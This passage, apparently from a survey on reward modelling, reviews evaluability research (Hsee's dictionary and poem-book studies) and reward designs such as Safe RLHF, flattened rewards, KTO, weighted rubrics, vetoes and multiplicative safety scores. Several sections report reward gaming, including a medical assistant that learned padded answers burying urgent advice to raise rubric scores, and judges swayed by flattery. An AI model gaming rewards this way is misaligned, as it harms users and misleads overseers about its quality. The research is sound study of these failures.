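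None of the studies above included this experiment. Zheng and colleagues came closest, by having people and reward models judge the same styles of response. But the best style they tested was a full answer, so they couldn't measure delight at anything beyond it, and they didn't vary how the reward models were trained. Christian and colleagues used a graded scale, but it measured the emotional value of words, not satisfaction with an answer.

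Jiang and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, making the higher-scoring answer in a pair worse or the lower-scoring one better. In a dataset of long answers, at least one of the 15 changes for the worse reversed the order in 83% of pairs, and at least one change for the better did so in 39%. In a dataset of short, helpful answers, the figures were 81% and 98%. Both kinds of change had to overcome the same gap in scores, but this wasn't a test of asymmetry because the researchers didn't grade the changes by size or ask people how much better or worse each one made the answer.

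## How the form of the question changes the answer

Annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt, while users usually see one. If people weigh failures differently when comparing answers, a reward model could reproduce annotators' choices perfectly and still misjudge what satisfies users. Psychologists have studied this difference since the early 1990s, mostly with consumer goods.

### A torn cover and twice as many entries

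Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary, for which they planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and named a price for each, while the rest saw only one. These were the average prices:

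| Dictionary | Judged alone | Compared |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Students who saw only one dictionary valued it more if it was the intact one, while students who saw both valued the longer one more. The $4 difference in the first column could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the columns is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

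Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects what they would pay until they have a second dictionary to compare it with. Everyone knows that a torn cover is worse than an intact one. Students who see both dictionaries therefore give more weight to the number of entries and relatively less to the torn cover.

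If this is right, telling people how to interpret the difficult attribute should make the reversal disappear. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe another experiment, in which 202 students priced one or both of two CD players. One player had less distortion, and the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Students who saw only one player offered an average of $256 for the 20-disc player and $212 for the one with less distortion. Students who saw both offered $204 and $228. Other students also learned the range of distortion in most players on the market. They offered more for the player with less distortion in both settings, $222 versus $177 when they saw only one player and $222 versus $186 when they saw both.

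### What people need to know to judge one thing

A further experiment shows how much a single judgement depends on background knowledge. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score:

| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
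| The average score (1,250) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400) | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only the average score separated good scores from bad ones but barely distinguished between scores within each group. Those who knew the worst and best scores rated all four differently. Ratings of the same attribute therefore formed a nearly flat line, a step or a slope, depending on what the raters knew. A bend in people's satisfaction with an assistant could likewise reflect what they know about assistants as well as what they want from them.

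Attributes that are either present or absent are usually easy to judge on their own. Hsee and colleagues point out that people don't need a second vase to know that a broken one is worse than an intact one.

### Choosing for someone who will see one option

People who compare options also tend to overestimate how much differences of degree will matter to someone who has only one of them. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine they were selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others saw one figure each.

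| Copies sold | Students who saw one figure | Students who saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 7.14 | 3.34 |
| 160 | 7.57 | 6.26 |
| 240 | 7.86 | 8.54 |

Among students who saw one sales figure, the first 80 sales added 4.96 points of happiness and the next 160 added 0.72. Among those who saw all four, the first 80 added 1.68 and the next 160 added 5.20. Seeing all four figures changed both the curvature and the neutral point. If 5 counts as neutral, selling 80 copies pleased students who saw only that figure and disappointed those who compared it with 240. So even the mildest claim about asymmetry, which concerns only the neutral point, depends on whether people judge one thing or several.

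Hsee and Zhang found no such difference when the students imagined letter grades for the book instead of sales. Students know from long experience how good a B is, so they don't need to compare it with an A.

Their last experiment is the closest to an annotator's job. Some of the 243 participants, students at a Chinese university, chose between two options for strangers who would never know there had been a choice. The stranger would either write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. The participants were told to choose whatever would make the stranger happiest, and 65% chose the failure with the larger chocolate. But students who were given that option without seeing the other rated their experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 2.41 for those given the success and the smaller chocolate. The size of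 the chocolate made no measurable difference to people who saw only one size.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) reports replications of two of the earlier experiments with 824 online participants. The poem-book result was replicated, but the experiment using lists of positive or negative words did not clearly show the bias. The original word-list experiment had measured real feelings as well as imagined ones, so the unclear replication weakens the evidence about actual experience.

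### Defects in an assistant's answer

Several experiments suggest that defects count for more when people judge one option alone than when they compare options. *The role of negative features in joint and separate evaluation* (Willemsen and Keren, 2004) reports three experiments on options with both good and poor attributes. The poor attributes had more weight when people rated the options separately than when they rated them together. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more than other people valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

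A replication supports the finding about single options better than the finding about comparisons. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their replication of the 1998 experiments as mostly successful. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a conference talk on a replication with 403 participants, reports that people who judged one option again valued the smaller one more in every study, with effects of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. The preference for the larger option in direct comparison shrank from 0.92 to 0.33 in one study and from 0.37 to 0.09 in another. According to the talk, the proposed mechanism may therefore be wrong, even though the effect on single judgements is real.

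If a reader knows that a literature summary cites an invented paper, they can judge that flaw without seeing another summary, as with a broken plate. Insight is harder to judge alone, like the number of dictionary entries, because a student new to the topic can't tell how insightful a summary could have been until they see a better one. Suppose a student who sees one summary gives 1 point for insight and deducts 4 for an invented paper, while an annotator who compares two summaries gives 4 points for the insight and deducts 3. The annotator will then usually choose the insightful summary with the invented paper over the plain honest one, by a margin of 1 point, but the student would have been happier with the honest one, by 3 points. The Bradley-Terry formula would reproduce the annotator's choices correctly, so it would not be at fault.

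Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on users of assistants, and exceptions are likely because comparison can reveal some failures that readers would otherwise miss. If two summaries give different dates for the same experiment, the annotator learns that at least one is wrong. If only one mentions that a journal retracted a key paper, the omission in the other becomes obvious. For failures like these, pairwise comparisons would give must-be attributes more weight than users do.

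Experienced users may also be able to judge a response without comparing it to another. Someone who has read hundreds of summaries from assistants knows what a good one looks like. If so, the gap between annotators' and users' judgments should be largest for new users and unfamiliar tasks.

Single judgements can also mislead. A music student who uses a dictionary for years will probably benefit more from another 10,000 entries than from an intact cover. A student may also be satisfied with a shallow summary because nothing in it looks wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to ask about one answer at a time if they want satisfied users, but they may need a comparison to find out which summary is deeper and would help users more.

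### Ratings and choices for the same answers

The first large comparison of the two formats with language models seemed to show a sharp conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers. They converted the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. The two sets of choices disagreed for nearly 60% of pairs, both for human judges and for GPT-3.5.

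Most of these disagreements involve ties. The table breaks down the 500 human comparisons and the 42,000 by GPT-3.5:

| Ratings and choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 41% | 42% |
| Disagree because only one format gives a tie | 45% | 49% |
| Favor opposite answers | 14% | 9% |

Many disagreements would also have arisen without any change of format, because people often disagree about answers from the same small model. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agreed on choices by counting a full point for a match and half a point when only one of two judgements was a tie. One person's choices scored 62.7% against the majority of three others. By the same scoring, the ratings and choices in the table score 63%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that changing the question caused more disagreement than changing the person.

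The article is unclear on whether the format shifts judgements in a consistent direction, which is what matters for must-be attributes. Its abstract reports that annotators rated dense answers higher but preferred accuracy in direct comparisons, the opposite of what the torn dictionary cover would suggest. In an example in the main text, annotators chose the denser answer in a comparison but rated it lower, partly because it didn't seem to follow the instructions. This fits the dictionary result, but it is only one case.

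There is some evidence that the format affects the finished assistant. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 prompts. People then judged the picks against a stronger model's answers. When people judged by choosing between answers, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and randomly chosen answers won 33.9%. When people rated answers one at a time, the two models' picks improved on random answers by 4.3 and 5 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on choices thus showed an advantage only when people judged by choosing.

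Language models acting as judges also seem more easily distracted when they compare answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), judges had to assess only how well answers followed instructions. Adding an assertive tone, padding or flattery changed their pairwise choices more often than their scores for single answers. The judges tended not to call a tie, even when two answers were designed to be equally good. Their pairwise accuracy fell substantially when the worse answer was the assertive one, especially if its flaws were mild.

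Part of this difference comes from the response format. A small difference between two answers can decide a forced choice, but it may not be enough to move a score from 7 to 8. Scores are therefore less affected by irrelevant polish, but also less sensitive to small, real improvements. This is consistent with the dictionary experiment, in that a difference people or models might barely notice in a single answer can decide a comparison between two.

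### Draws and "both are bad" votes

Public arenas already collect some information about whether answers are good enough. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known one, which ranks language models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers. Instead of choosing a winner, visitors can call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The standard rankings count either vote as a draw, so they don't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones.

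Rating systems from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this assumption on three real datasets with four rating systems. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved prediction accuracy on later votes by a relative 1–3%, even though those votes still included draws. A prompt's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the closeness of the two models' ratings did.

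This suggests that draws mostly reflect the prompt. Two models that both name a color of the rainbow will draw because neither can do better, and two that both fail at a hard proof may draw because neither answer is useful. Such votes add noise to a ranking of models, but a researcher would need them to find the neutral point, and would need to keep the two kinds of draw separate. Reward model training usually discards them. Bansal and colleagues dropped every tied pair before training on choices because the standard formula can't learn from ties, which made up 31% of the choices in their human data.

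Asking for "both are bad" votes takes almost no effort, but these votes, like the similar label in HelpSteer3-Preference, don't show whether the losing answer in other pairs was acceptable. Voters may also be too lenient. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, two below-average products can look better side by side than either does alone, because people notice what each does comparatively well. Visitors to an arena might therefore not vote "both are bad" on two answers that would have disappointed them separately.

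### Verdicts, quality levels and other questions

An accept/reject verdict on a single answer directly gives the scale a fixed point. But it provides little information about answers far from that point, because nearly everyone gives the same verdict on them. It therefore barely separates excellent answers from good ones, or disastrous failures from bad ones. Comparisons measure the size of large gaps poorly for the same reason.

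The wording of a yes-or-no question determines where on the scale it is informative. The hearts that users gave Meta's assistant were also yes-or-no labels for single answers, but users gave them only to answers that delighted them, so the hearts didn't show which answers had failed. "Would you have been better off without this answer?" would identify the failures but not the answers that delighted users.

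Ordinal quality levels provide more than one threshold. With the labels good, normal and bad, losing a must-be attribute should often move an answer from normal to bad, while adding a delight should move it from normal to good. A performance attribute should move the answer down when it is lost and up when it is added. Labels alone therefore need at least three levels to distinguish Kano's main categories.

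*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses these three labels alongside ordinary comparisons. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and predicts a choice from the chance that one answer's rating is higher than the other's. A fixed scale doesn't supply a neutral point by itself, because training on comparisons alone pushes chosen answers toward the top and rejected ones toward the bottom, even when both are excellent. The labels give regions of the scale a meaning, and only some of the data needs them.

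Across four model sizes, adding the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks only slightly, by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. But these benchmarks mainly test ranking, which doesn't require a neutral point, so the result shows only that the labels did no serious harm to ranking. Testing their main benefit would require checking whether people are dissatisfied with the answers that the model rates as bad.

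Best-worst choice asks raters to pick the best and the worst of several answers. With four answers, those two picks settle five of the six possible pairs. This format should also be good at catching rare failures. If 1% of summaries contain an invented paper, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one such summary, and each of these pairs gives one useful comparison. About 4% of sets of four contain exactly one, and raters who pick it as the worst rank it below three others. That is roughly three times as many useful comparisons for each summary read, although the three comparisons from each set aren't independent.

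The drawbacks are that raters must keep four long answers in mind and that the neutral point is still missing, so the worst of four excellent summaries gets the same label as the worst of four terrible ones. Market researchers sometimes solve the second problem by also asking which options are good enough, which in effect adds accept/reject verdicts.

Kano's paired questions would reveal the most about a single attribute, because raters judge its presence and its absence separately. With an assistant, researchers could edit an answer so that it has or lacks the attribute, then ask raters how satisfied they are with the version they see. This would avoid the imagined reactions that Chapman and Callegaro object to, but the overlapping answer options would still need replacing.

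Different people would have to judge the two versions, or the same people at different times, because seeing both could change their judgments. In the poem-book experiment, 80 sales went from a success to a disappointment once people saw the alternatives. The method would also take considerable work, since every attribute needs its own edited answers, and it is difficult to change one attribute without affecting others. For instance, removing the invented papers from a summary may also make it shorter.

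### A comparison and two verdicts

A protocol that takes less work combines a comparison with an acceptability verdict on each answer. The rater reads one summary, says whether it is acceptable, does the same for the other, and then chooses between them. The rater reads the same amount as in an ordinary comparison and makes two extra clicks for the verdicts.

This is enough to separate the two cases that comparisons confuse. Suppose that a plain summary with real citations scores 0, a plain one with invented papers scores −2 and an insightful one with real citations scores 2. Raters then choose real citations over invented ones 88% of the time, and insight over its absence 88% of the time. If the threshold for acceptance is 0 and each rater's two verdicts are independent, 100 raters would answer as follows:

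| Out of 100 raters | Real citations against invented ones | Insightful against plain, both with real citations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 88 | 88 |
| Accept both | 6 | 44 |
| Accept only the better one | 44 | 44 |
| Accept only the worse one | 6 | 6 |
| Accept neither | 44 | 6 |

The cases differ only in how often raters accept both summaries and how often they accept neither. Those two rows add up to 50 in each column, so merging "both good" with "both bad" would lose the distinction again. Twenty raters would be enough to show the difference, since about nine would reject both summaries in the citation case and about one in the insight case.

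Raters should judge each summary on its own before comparing the two, because the comparison gives them a standard that a user would lack. Hsee and colleagues note that people who judge options in sequence may remember the earlier one, so only the first judgment is entirely independent. Showing half of the raters the summaries in the opposite order would provide independent first judgments of both.

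The answer also depends on the threshold for calling a summary acceptable. A plain, honest summary is probably acceptable to more than half of readers, even if it leaves them neutral. If the real threshold is −1 instead of 0, raters accept 73% of the plain summaries with real citations and 27% of those with invented ones. A performance attribute would produce the same percentages with a threshold of 0, so a researcher who took "acceptable" to mean "neutral" would misclassify real citations as a performance attribute. Asking whether the summary leaves the rater satisfied, dissatisfied or neither would avoid this error.

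The same protocol can detect a conflict between the two kinds of judgement. If raters often choose a summary they had rejected over one they had accepted, comparing the summaries has changed what they care about, as it did with the dictionaries. Some of these reversals will occur by chance, so researchers would need to check whether they cluster around particular attributes, for example whether raters choose the more insightful summary even when they know it cites invented papers.

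The verdicts also add to the test for a veto, because they let researchers see whether adding insight to a summary with invented papers makes raters accept it, as well as whether it makes them choose it. If acceptance stayed near zero as insight increased, that would suggest a veto, provided that raters know which papers are invented and that the same insight clearly improves honest summaries.

### The case against absolute judgements

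Developers have good reason to prefer comparisons, because people use rating scales differently. One person's 4 can mean the same as another's 6. If strict raters happen to judge most of the summaries with invented papers, those summaries will seem worse than they are. In a comparison, a rater's strictness affects both answers equally and cancels out. The neutral point cancels out in the same way, so any question that recovers it also brings back differences in strictness.

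Researchers can reduce the problem by having each rater judge many answers and estimating how strict that rater is. This accounts for differences between raters but not for a shift that affects them all. If every rater becomes stricter over a year, the ratings alone don't show whether the raters changed or the answers got worse. Having raters score the same set of old answers every few weeks would reveal the drift.

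Some drift is useful information, however. Raters who have got used to better assistants may reject a summary because it does not link to its sources, even though they would have accepted it a year earlier. Their neutral point has moved, as Kano's theory predicts, and users' neutral points have probably moved too. The repeated answers would show that raters had become harsher, but not whether the cause was rising expectations or fatigue. Giving the same answers to new raters with similar experience of assistants would help to separate the two, since they would share the expectations but not the fatigue.

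Ratings also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of answers scored above the middle, and people often gave a perfect 7. Bunching produces ties. When the researchers derived choices from ratings, 41% of the pairs were ties, compared with 31% when people chose directly. Bunching also leaves raters little room to score one very good answer above another, so ratings are likely to miss delights that a direct comparison would detect.

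These data make it harder to tell whether people agree less on ratings than on choices, because agreement was poor on both. One person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on the seven-point scale, more than the 0.89 expected between two people picking at random among 5, 6 and 7. People agreed on 62.7% of choices, not much more than the roughly 55% expected by chance, given how often they chose each answer or called a tie. The answers came from a small 2023 model and may have been too similar in quality for either format to work well.

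Agreement also depends on what raters know. In the exam experiment, students who knew nothing about the scores rated the worst and best scores almost the same, while those who knew the range rated them more than 5 points apart. Showing raters a few example summaries, from unacceptable to excellent, should also make their ratings more informative. The examples would influence where raters put the neutral point, so developers would have to choose examples that match what users have come to expect.

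## Rewards that treat failures and extras differently

A developer who knows which summaries users would reject still has to build that knowledge into the reward. Researchers have proposed five main ways to do this: capping a separate score for failures, flattening high scores, weighting good and bad examples differently, checking answers against rubrics, and multiplying scores. All five can make it harder for insight to offset an invented citation, but only some prevent insight from doing so.

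### One failure under three rules

Suppose a developer scores summaries separately for citations and insight, with an adequate summary scoring 0 on each. Real citations score 1 and invented ones −2. A plain summary scores 0 for insight and an insightful one scores 4. The developer could add the two scores directly, or first replace each score z with log(1/(1 + exp(−z))), which keeps falling as z drops below zero but never rises above 0. A third option is a veto, which gives 0 to any summary with an invented paper and otherwise converts the insight score z to a number between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

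| Summary | Sum | Flattened sum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citations, plain | 1 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Real citations, insightful | 5 | −0.3 | 0.98 |
| Invented citations, plain | −2 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Invented citations, insightful | 2 | −2.1 | 0 |

Under the simple sum, the insightful summary with invented citations scores higher than the plain honest one. A heavier weight on citations would reverse the order, but with any fixed weight, enough extra insight could still make up for the invented citations.

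Under the flattened sum, no amount of insight lets a summary with invented citations beat this honest one. Going from plain to infinitely insightful adds only 0.7 points, while inventing citations subtracts 1.8. A summary with invented citations can still win if the honest summary's insight score is about −1.7 or lower.

This protection comes from flattening the score for the extra. If the developer flattened only the citation score, insight would still add 4 points and invented citations would subtract only 1.8, so the wrong summary would win by more than it does under the plain sum. But flattening the extra conflicts with Kano's curves, in which a delight attribute should keep adding satisfaction.

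Under the veto, a summary with invented citations never scores higher than an honest one, but the trained assistant may still write it. Suppose the original assistant wrote the plain honest summary and the insightful one with invented citations equally often. Their rewards under the veto differ by only 0.5, so ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 1 would make the honest summary 1.6 times as common as the other. The flattened sum would make it 3.1 times as common. With β = 0.1, the ratio under the veto would be about 150.

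### Limits on a separate cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known constraint method, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it termed cost. Crowdworkers labeled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it for 14 categories of harm. They also compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The cost model learns from the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that pushes costs above zero for answers labeled unsafe and below zero for the rest. This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which comparisons alone could not establish.

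Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, which would be a veto. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

maximize average reward, subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a setting that makes the limit stricter. In practice, training maximizes reward − λ × cost, where the multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

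At any given moment, this is a weighted sum. Because the limit applies to the average cost, it also lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. If real citations have a cost of −1 and invented ones a cost of 2, an assistant could invent papers in a third of its summaries and still have an average cost of zero. Setting d to 0.5 would lower that share to a sixth. The method is therefore a trade-off with an adjustable weight, although it is meant to act as a veto. It resembles a must-be attribute in one respect: once the assistant as a whole is safe enough, further safety adds little to its reward.

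After three rounds of training, the small model's share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found its answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In theory, some fixed weight should lead to the same ideal assistant, so the method's advantage probably comes from finding the right weight during training rather than from representing a different kind of preference.

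Later work mostly tightens the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each answer as a cost of at most zero, which is stricter than requiring a safe average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation. It also describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for a good average to hide a few terrible answers.

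### Flattening scores above a reference answer

The flattened sum in the example comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Their formula for one attribute is:

u = log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))) ]

where r is the answer's Bradley-Terry score and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The expression in brackets is the chance that an annotator would prefer the answer to the reference, so u is the logarithm of that chance.

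Suppose annotators would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Ideal training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, although a user might hardly notice the difference between them. Training on the flattened scores multiplies it by only about 1.01.

If the judgments are independent, the sum of an answer's flattened scores for several attributes is the logarithm of its chance of beating the reference on all of them. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 90% chance on each of two attributes with one that has 45% on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw scores have the same total, but the flattened sum favors the balanced answer, which has an 81% chance of beating both references, compared with 45% for the other. Independence is a strong assumption because of the halo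 effect.

Wang and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At every level of drift from the original model, training on flattened scores produced more answers that were above the original model's median on both attributes. That measure suits the method, which was designed to produce answers that do well on both. AI judges scored the answers, so the experiments don't show whether users were more satisfied. Training on flattened scores also reduced some unwanted behaviors, such as turning answers into lists and telling people to consult a professional.

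The reference answer was essential. Flattening scores around the arbitrary zero of the Bradley-Terry scale gave worse results than using raw scores. Subtracting the reference score without flattening changed nothing, as expected.

This design implements curvature and, like loss aversion, makes scores steeper below the reference than above it. However, the reference need not be the user's neutral point. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that." For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores. A reference that high leaves scores unflattened over much of their range. If the reference for insight in the running example were 6 points higher, the insightful summary with invented citations would win again.

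### Loss aversion in the training objective

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, went back to prospect theory itself. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains an assistant on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, without a separate reward model. An answer's implied reward r is the logarithm of how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the original model was. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the assistant has drifted overall. With σ for the logistic function, the value of an example is:

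desirable: λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

undesirable: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Training raises the average value, so it makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Setting λ_U above λ_D gives undesirable answers more weight, which is the method's version of loss aversion.

By default, however, both weights are 1. Raheja and Pochhi describe the losses as asymmetric because of loss aversion, but the standard settings contain none. Ethayarajh and colleagues even recommend giving the desirable examples as a group between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the undesirable ones. They varied the weight on good examples while keeping the weight on bad ones at 1, and got these benchmark scores:

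| Weight on good examples | General knowledge (MMLU) | Math (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

The first row corresponds to a loss aversion coefficient of 2, close to the average estimate for people. That setting scored worst on reasoning by a wide margin, and equal weights scored best on three of the four benchmarks. The shape of the value curve seems to matter more than the weights. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that flattens only for high values lowered the math score from 53.5 to 42.5.

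This is weak evidence about users, because the benchmarks mostly count correct answers and a model's score doesn't improve when its failures are less severe. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting bad examples more heavily may help when the main aim is to avoid harm, such as toxic language. No later study seems to have tested the weights separately from the rest of the method.

The labels also made the experiments a poor test of loss aversion. In most of them, the team labeled every winner in the pairwise data desirable and every loser undesirable, so an excellent answer that lost to a better one counted as bad. Judging each answer on its own would avoid this. Even then, giving all bad examples the same weight wouldn't distinguish a summary that lacks insight from one that invents papers.

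### Weighted rubrics

A rubric can treat failures and extras differently because it lists separate criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An AI judge then checks which criteria an answer meets. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

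The criteria are combined in an ordinary sum, so they don't work like Kano's categories, even though the labels sound similar. If inventing a paper is a pitfall, a summary that does it loses 0.9, but it can earn 1.0 by meeting one more important criterion and one more optional one, for a net gain of 0.1. The weights set how much each criterion matters, but they implement none of the four kinds of asymmetry.

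In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% over training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. A single rating may let the judge treat some failures as decisive, but nobody specified how the judge should do this.

HealthBench also uses a weighted rubric. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, divided by the maximum positive points. Negative points lower the score but don't disqualify an answer, so an answer with dangerous advice can still beat a safe one. If 20 points are available, an answer that earns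 all 20 but loses 10 for dangerous advice scores 0.5, while a safe answer that earns 8 scores 0.4.

Two papers describe the scoring differently, and the difference matters for severe failures. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a floor of zero on each answer's score, so a disastrous answer scores the same as a useless one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official method, lets single answers score below zero and applies the floor only to the average.

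### Vetoes and grouped criteria

Other teams have put explicit vetoes into rubrics. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a series of checks, each worth 0 or 1, so failing any of them reduces the reward to zero. The checks target tricks that an assistant might use to earn reward without improving. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for a correct final answer as well as for the other criteria. Multiplying by zero works as a veto only if ordinary rewards can't be negative, because otherwise a vetoed summary, at 0, would outscore an honest one at −1.

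The developers of the open model Rubicon-Preview combined a veto with a saturation rule, which makes further gains on a criterion worth less and less. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview did better than its starting model on several tests of open-ended writing but worse on two tests of following instructions. The comparison covers the whole training method, so it doesn't show what the veto or the saturation rule contributed.

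*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes much closer to isolating the rule for combining criteria. It trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and used an AI judge to score its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

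| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The assistant learned to write answers four times as long, where the urgent advice could come thousands of characters in. A test on the untrained model's answers explains why. Naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

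Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the rule for combining them matters. Strict vetoes had no clear advantage, since partial credit within groups and a single overall rating both did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring. None of the better methods rewards each criterion separately. The group scores are still added together, so an assistant can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. None of these rewards restored the original level of appropriateness, whereas training directly on example answers raised it to 66.3.

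These results cast doubt on whether a high HealthBench score shows that an assistant handles must-be attributes well. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics scored 69.3 on the benchmark, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2. That score measures coverage, and in the experiment above coverage rose while appropriateness fell sharply.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a softer alternative to a veto. It builds a graph of the dependencies between criteria, and adjusts the credit for a criterion when the ones it depends on probably aren't met. In the literature summary, a comparison of two camps' findings would earn little credit if one camp's papers didn't exist, but a clear explanation of memory tests could keep its credit.

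Studies compare rubrics with each other more often than they compare them directly with ordinary reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, argue that single scores and pairwise judgments miss the many sides of people's preferences. Their rubrics separate hard rules from general principles. The resulting reward model beat others of similar size by 6.8%, according to a summary of the paper, and assistants trained with it improved by 2.9% on average. These gains could come from spelling out the criteria, cleaner data or the hard rules, so they don't show that asymmetry helped.

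### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completions training, which the company used for GPT-5 in 2025, multiplies two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

reward = h × s

The reward is the product of helpfulness (h) and safety (s). A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has s = 0, so it earns no reward however helpful the answer is. Borderline violations get intermediate safety scores, which greater helpfulness can offset. For example, a fully helpful answer with s = 0.5 earns as much as a perfectly safe one with h = 0.5.

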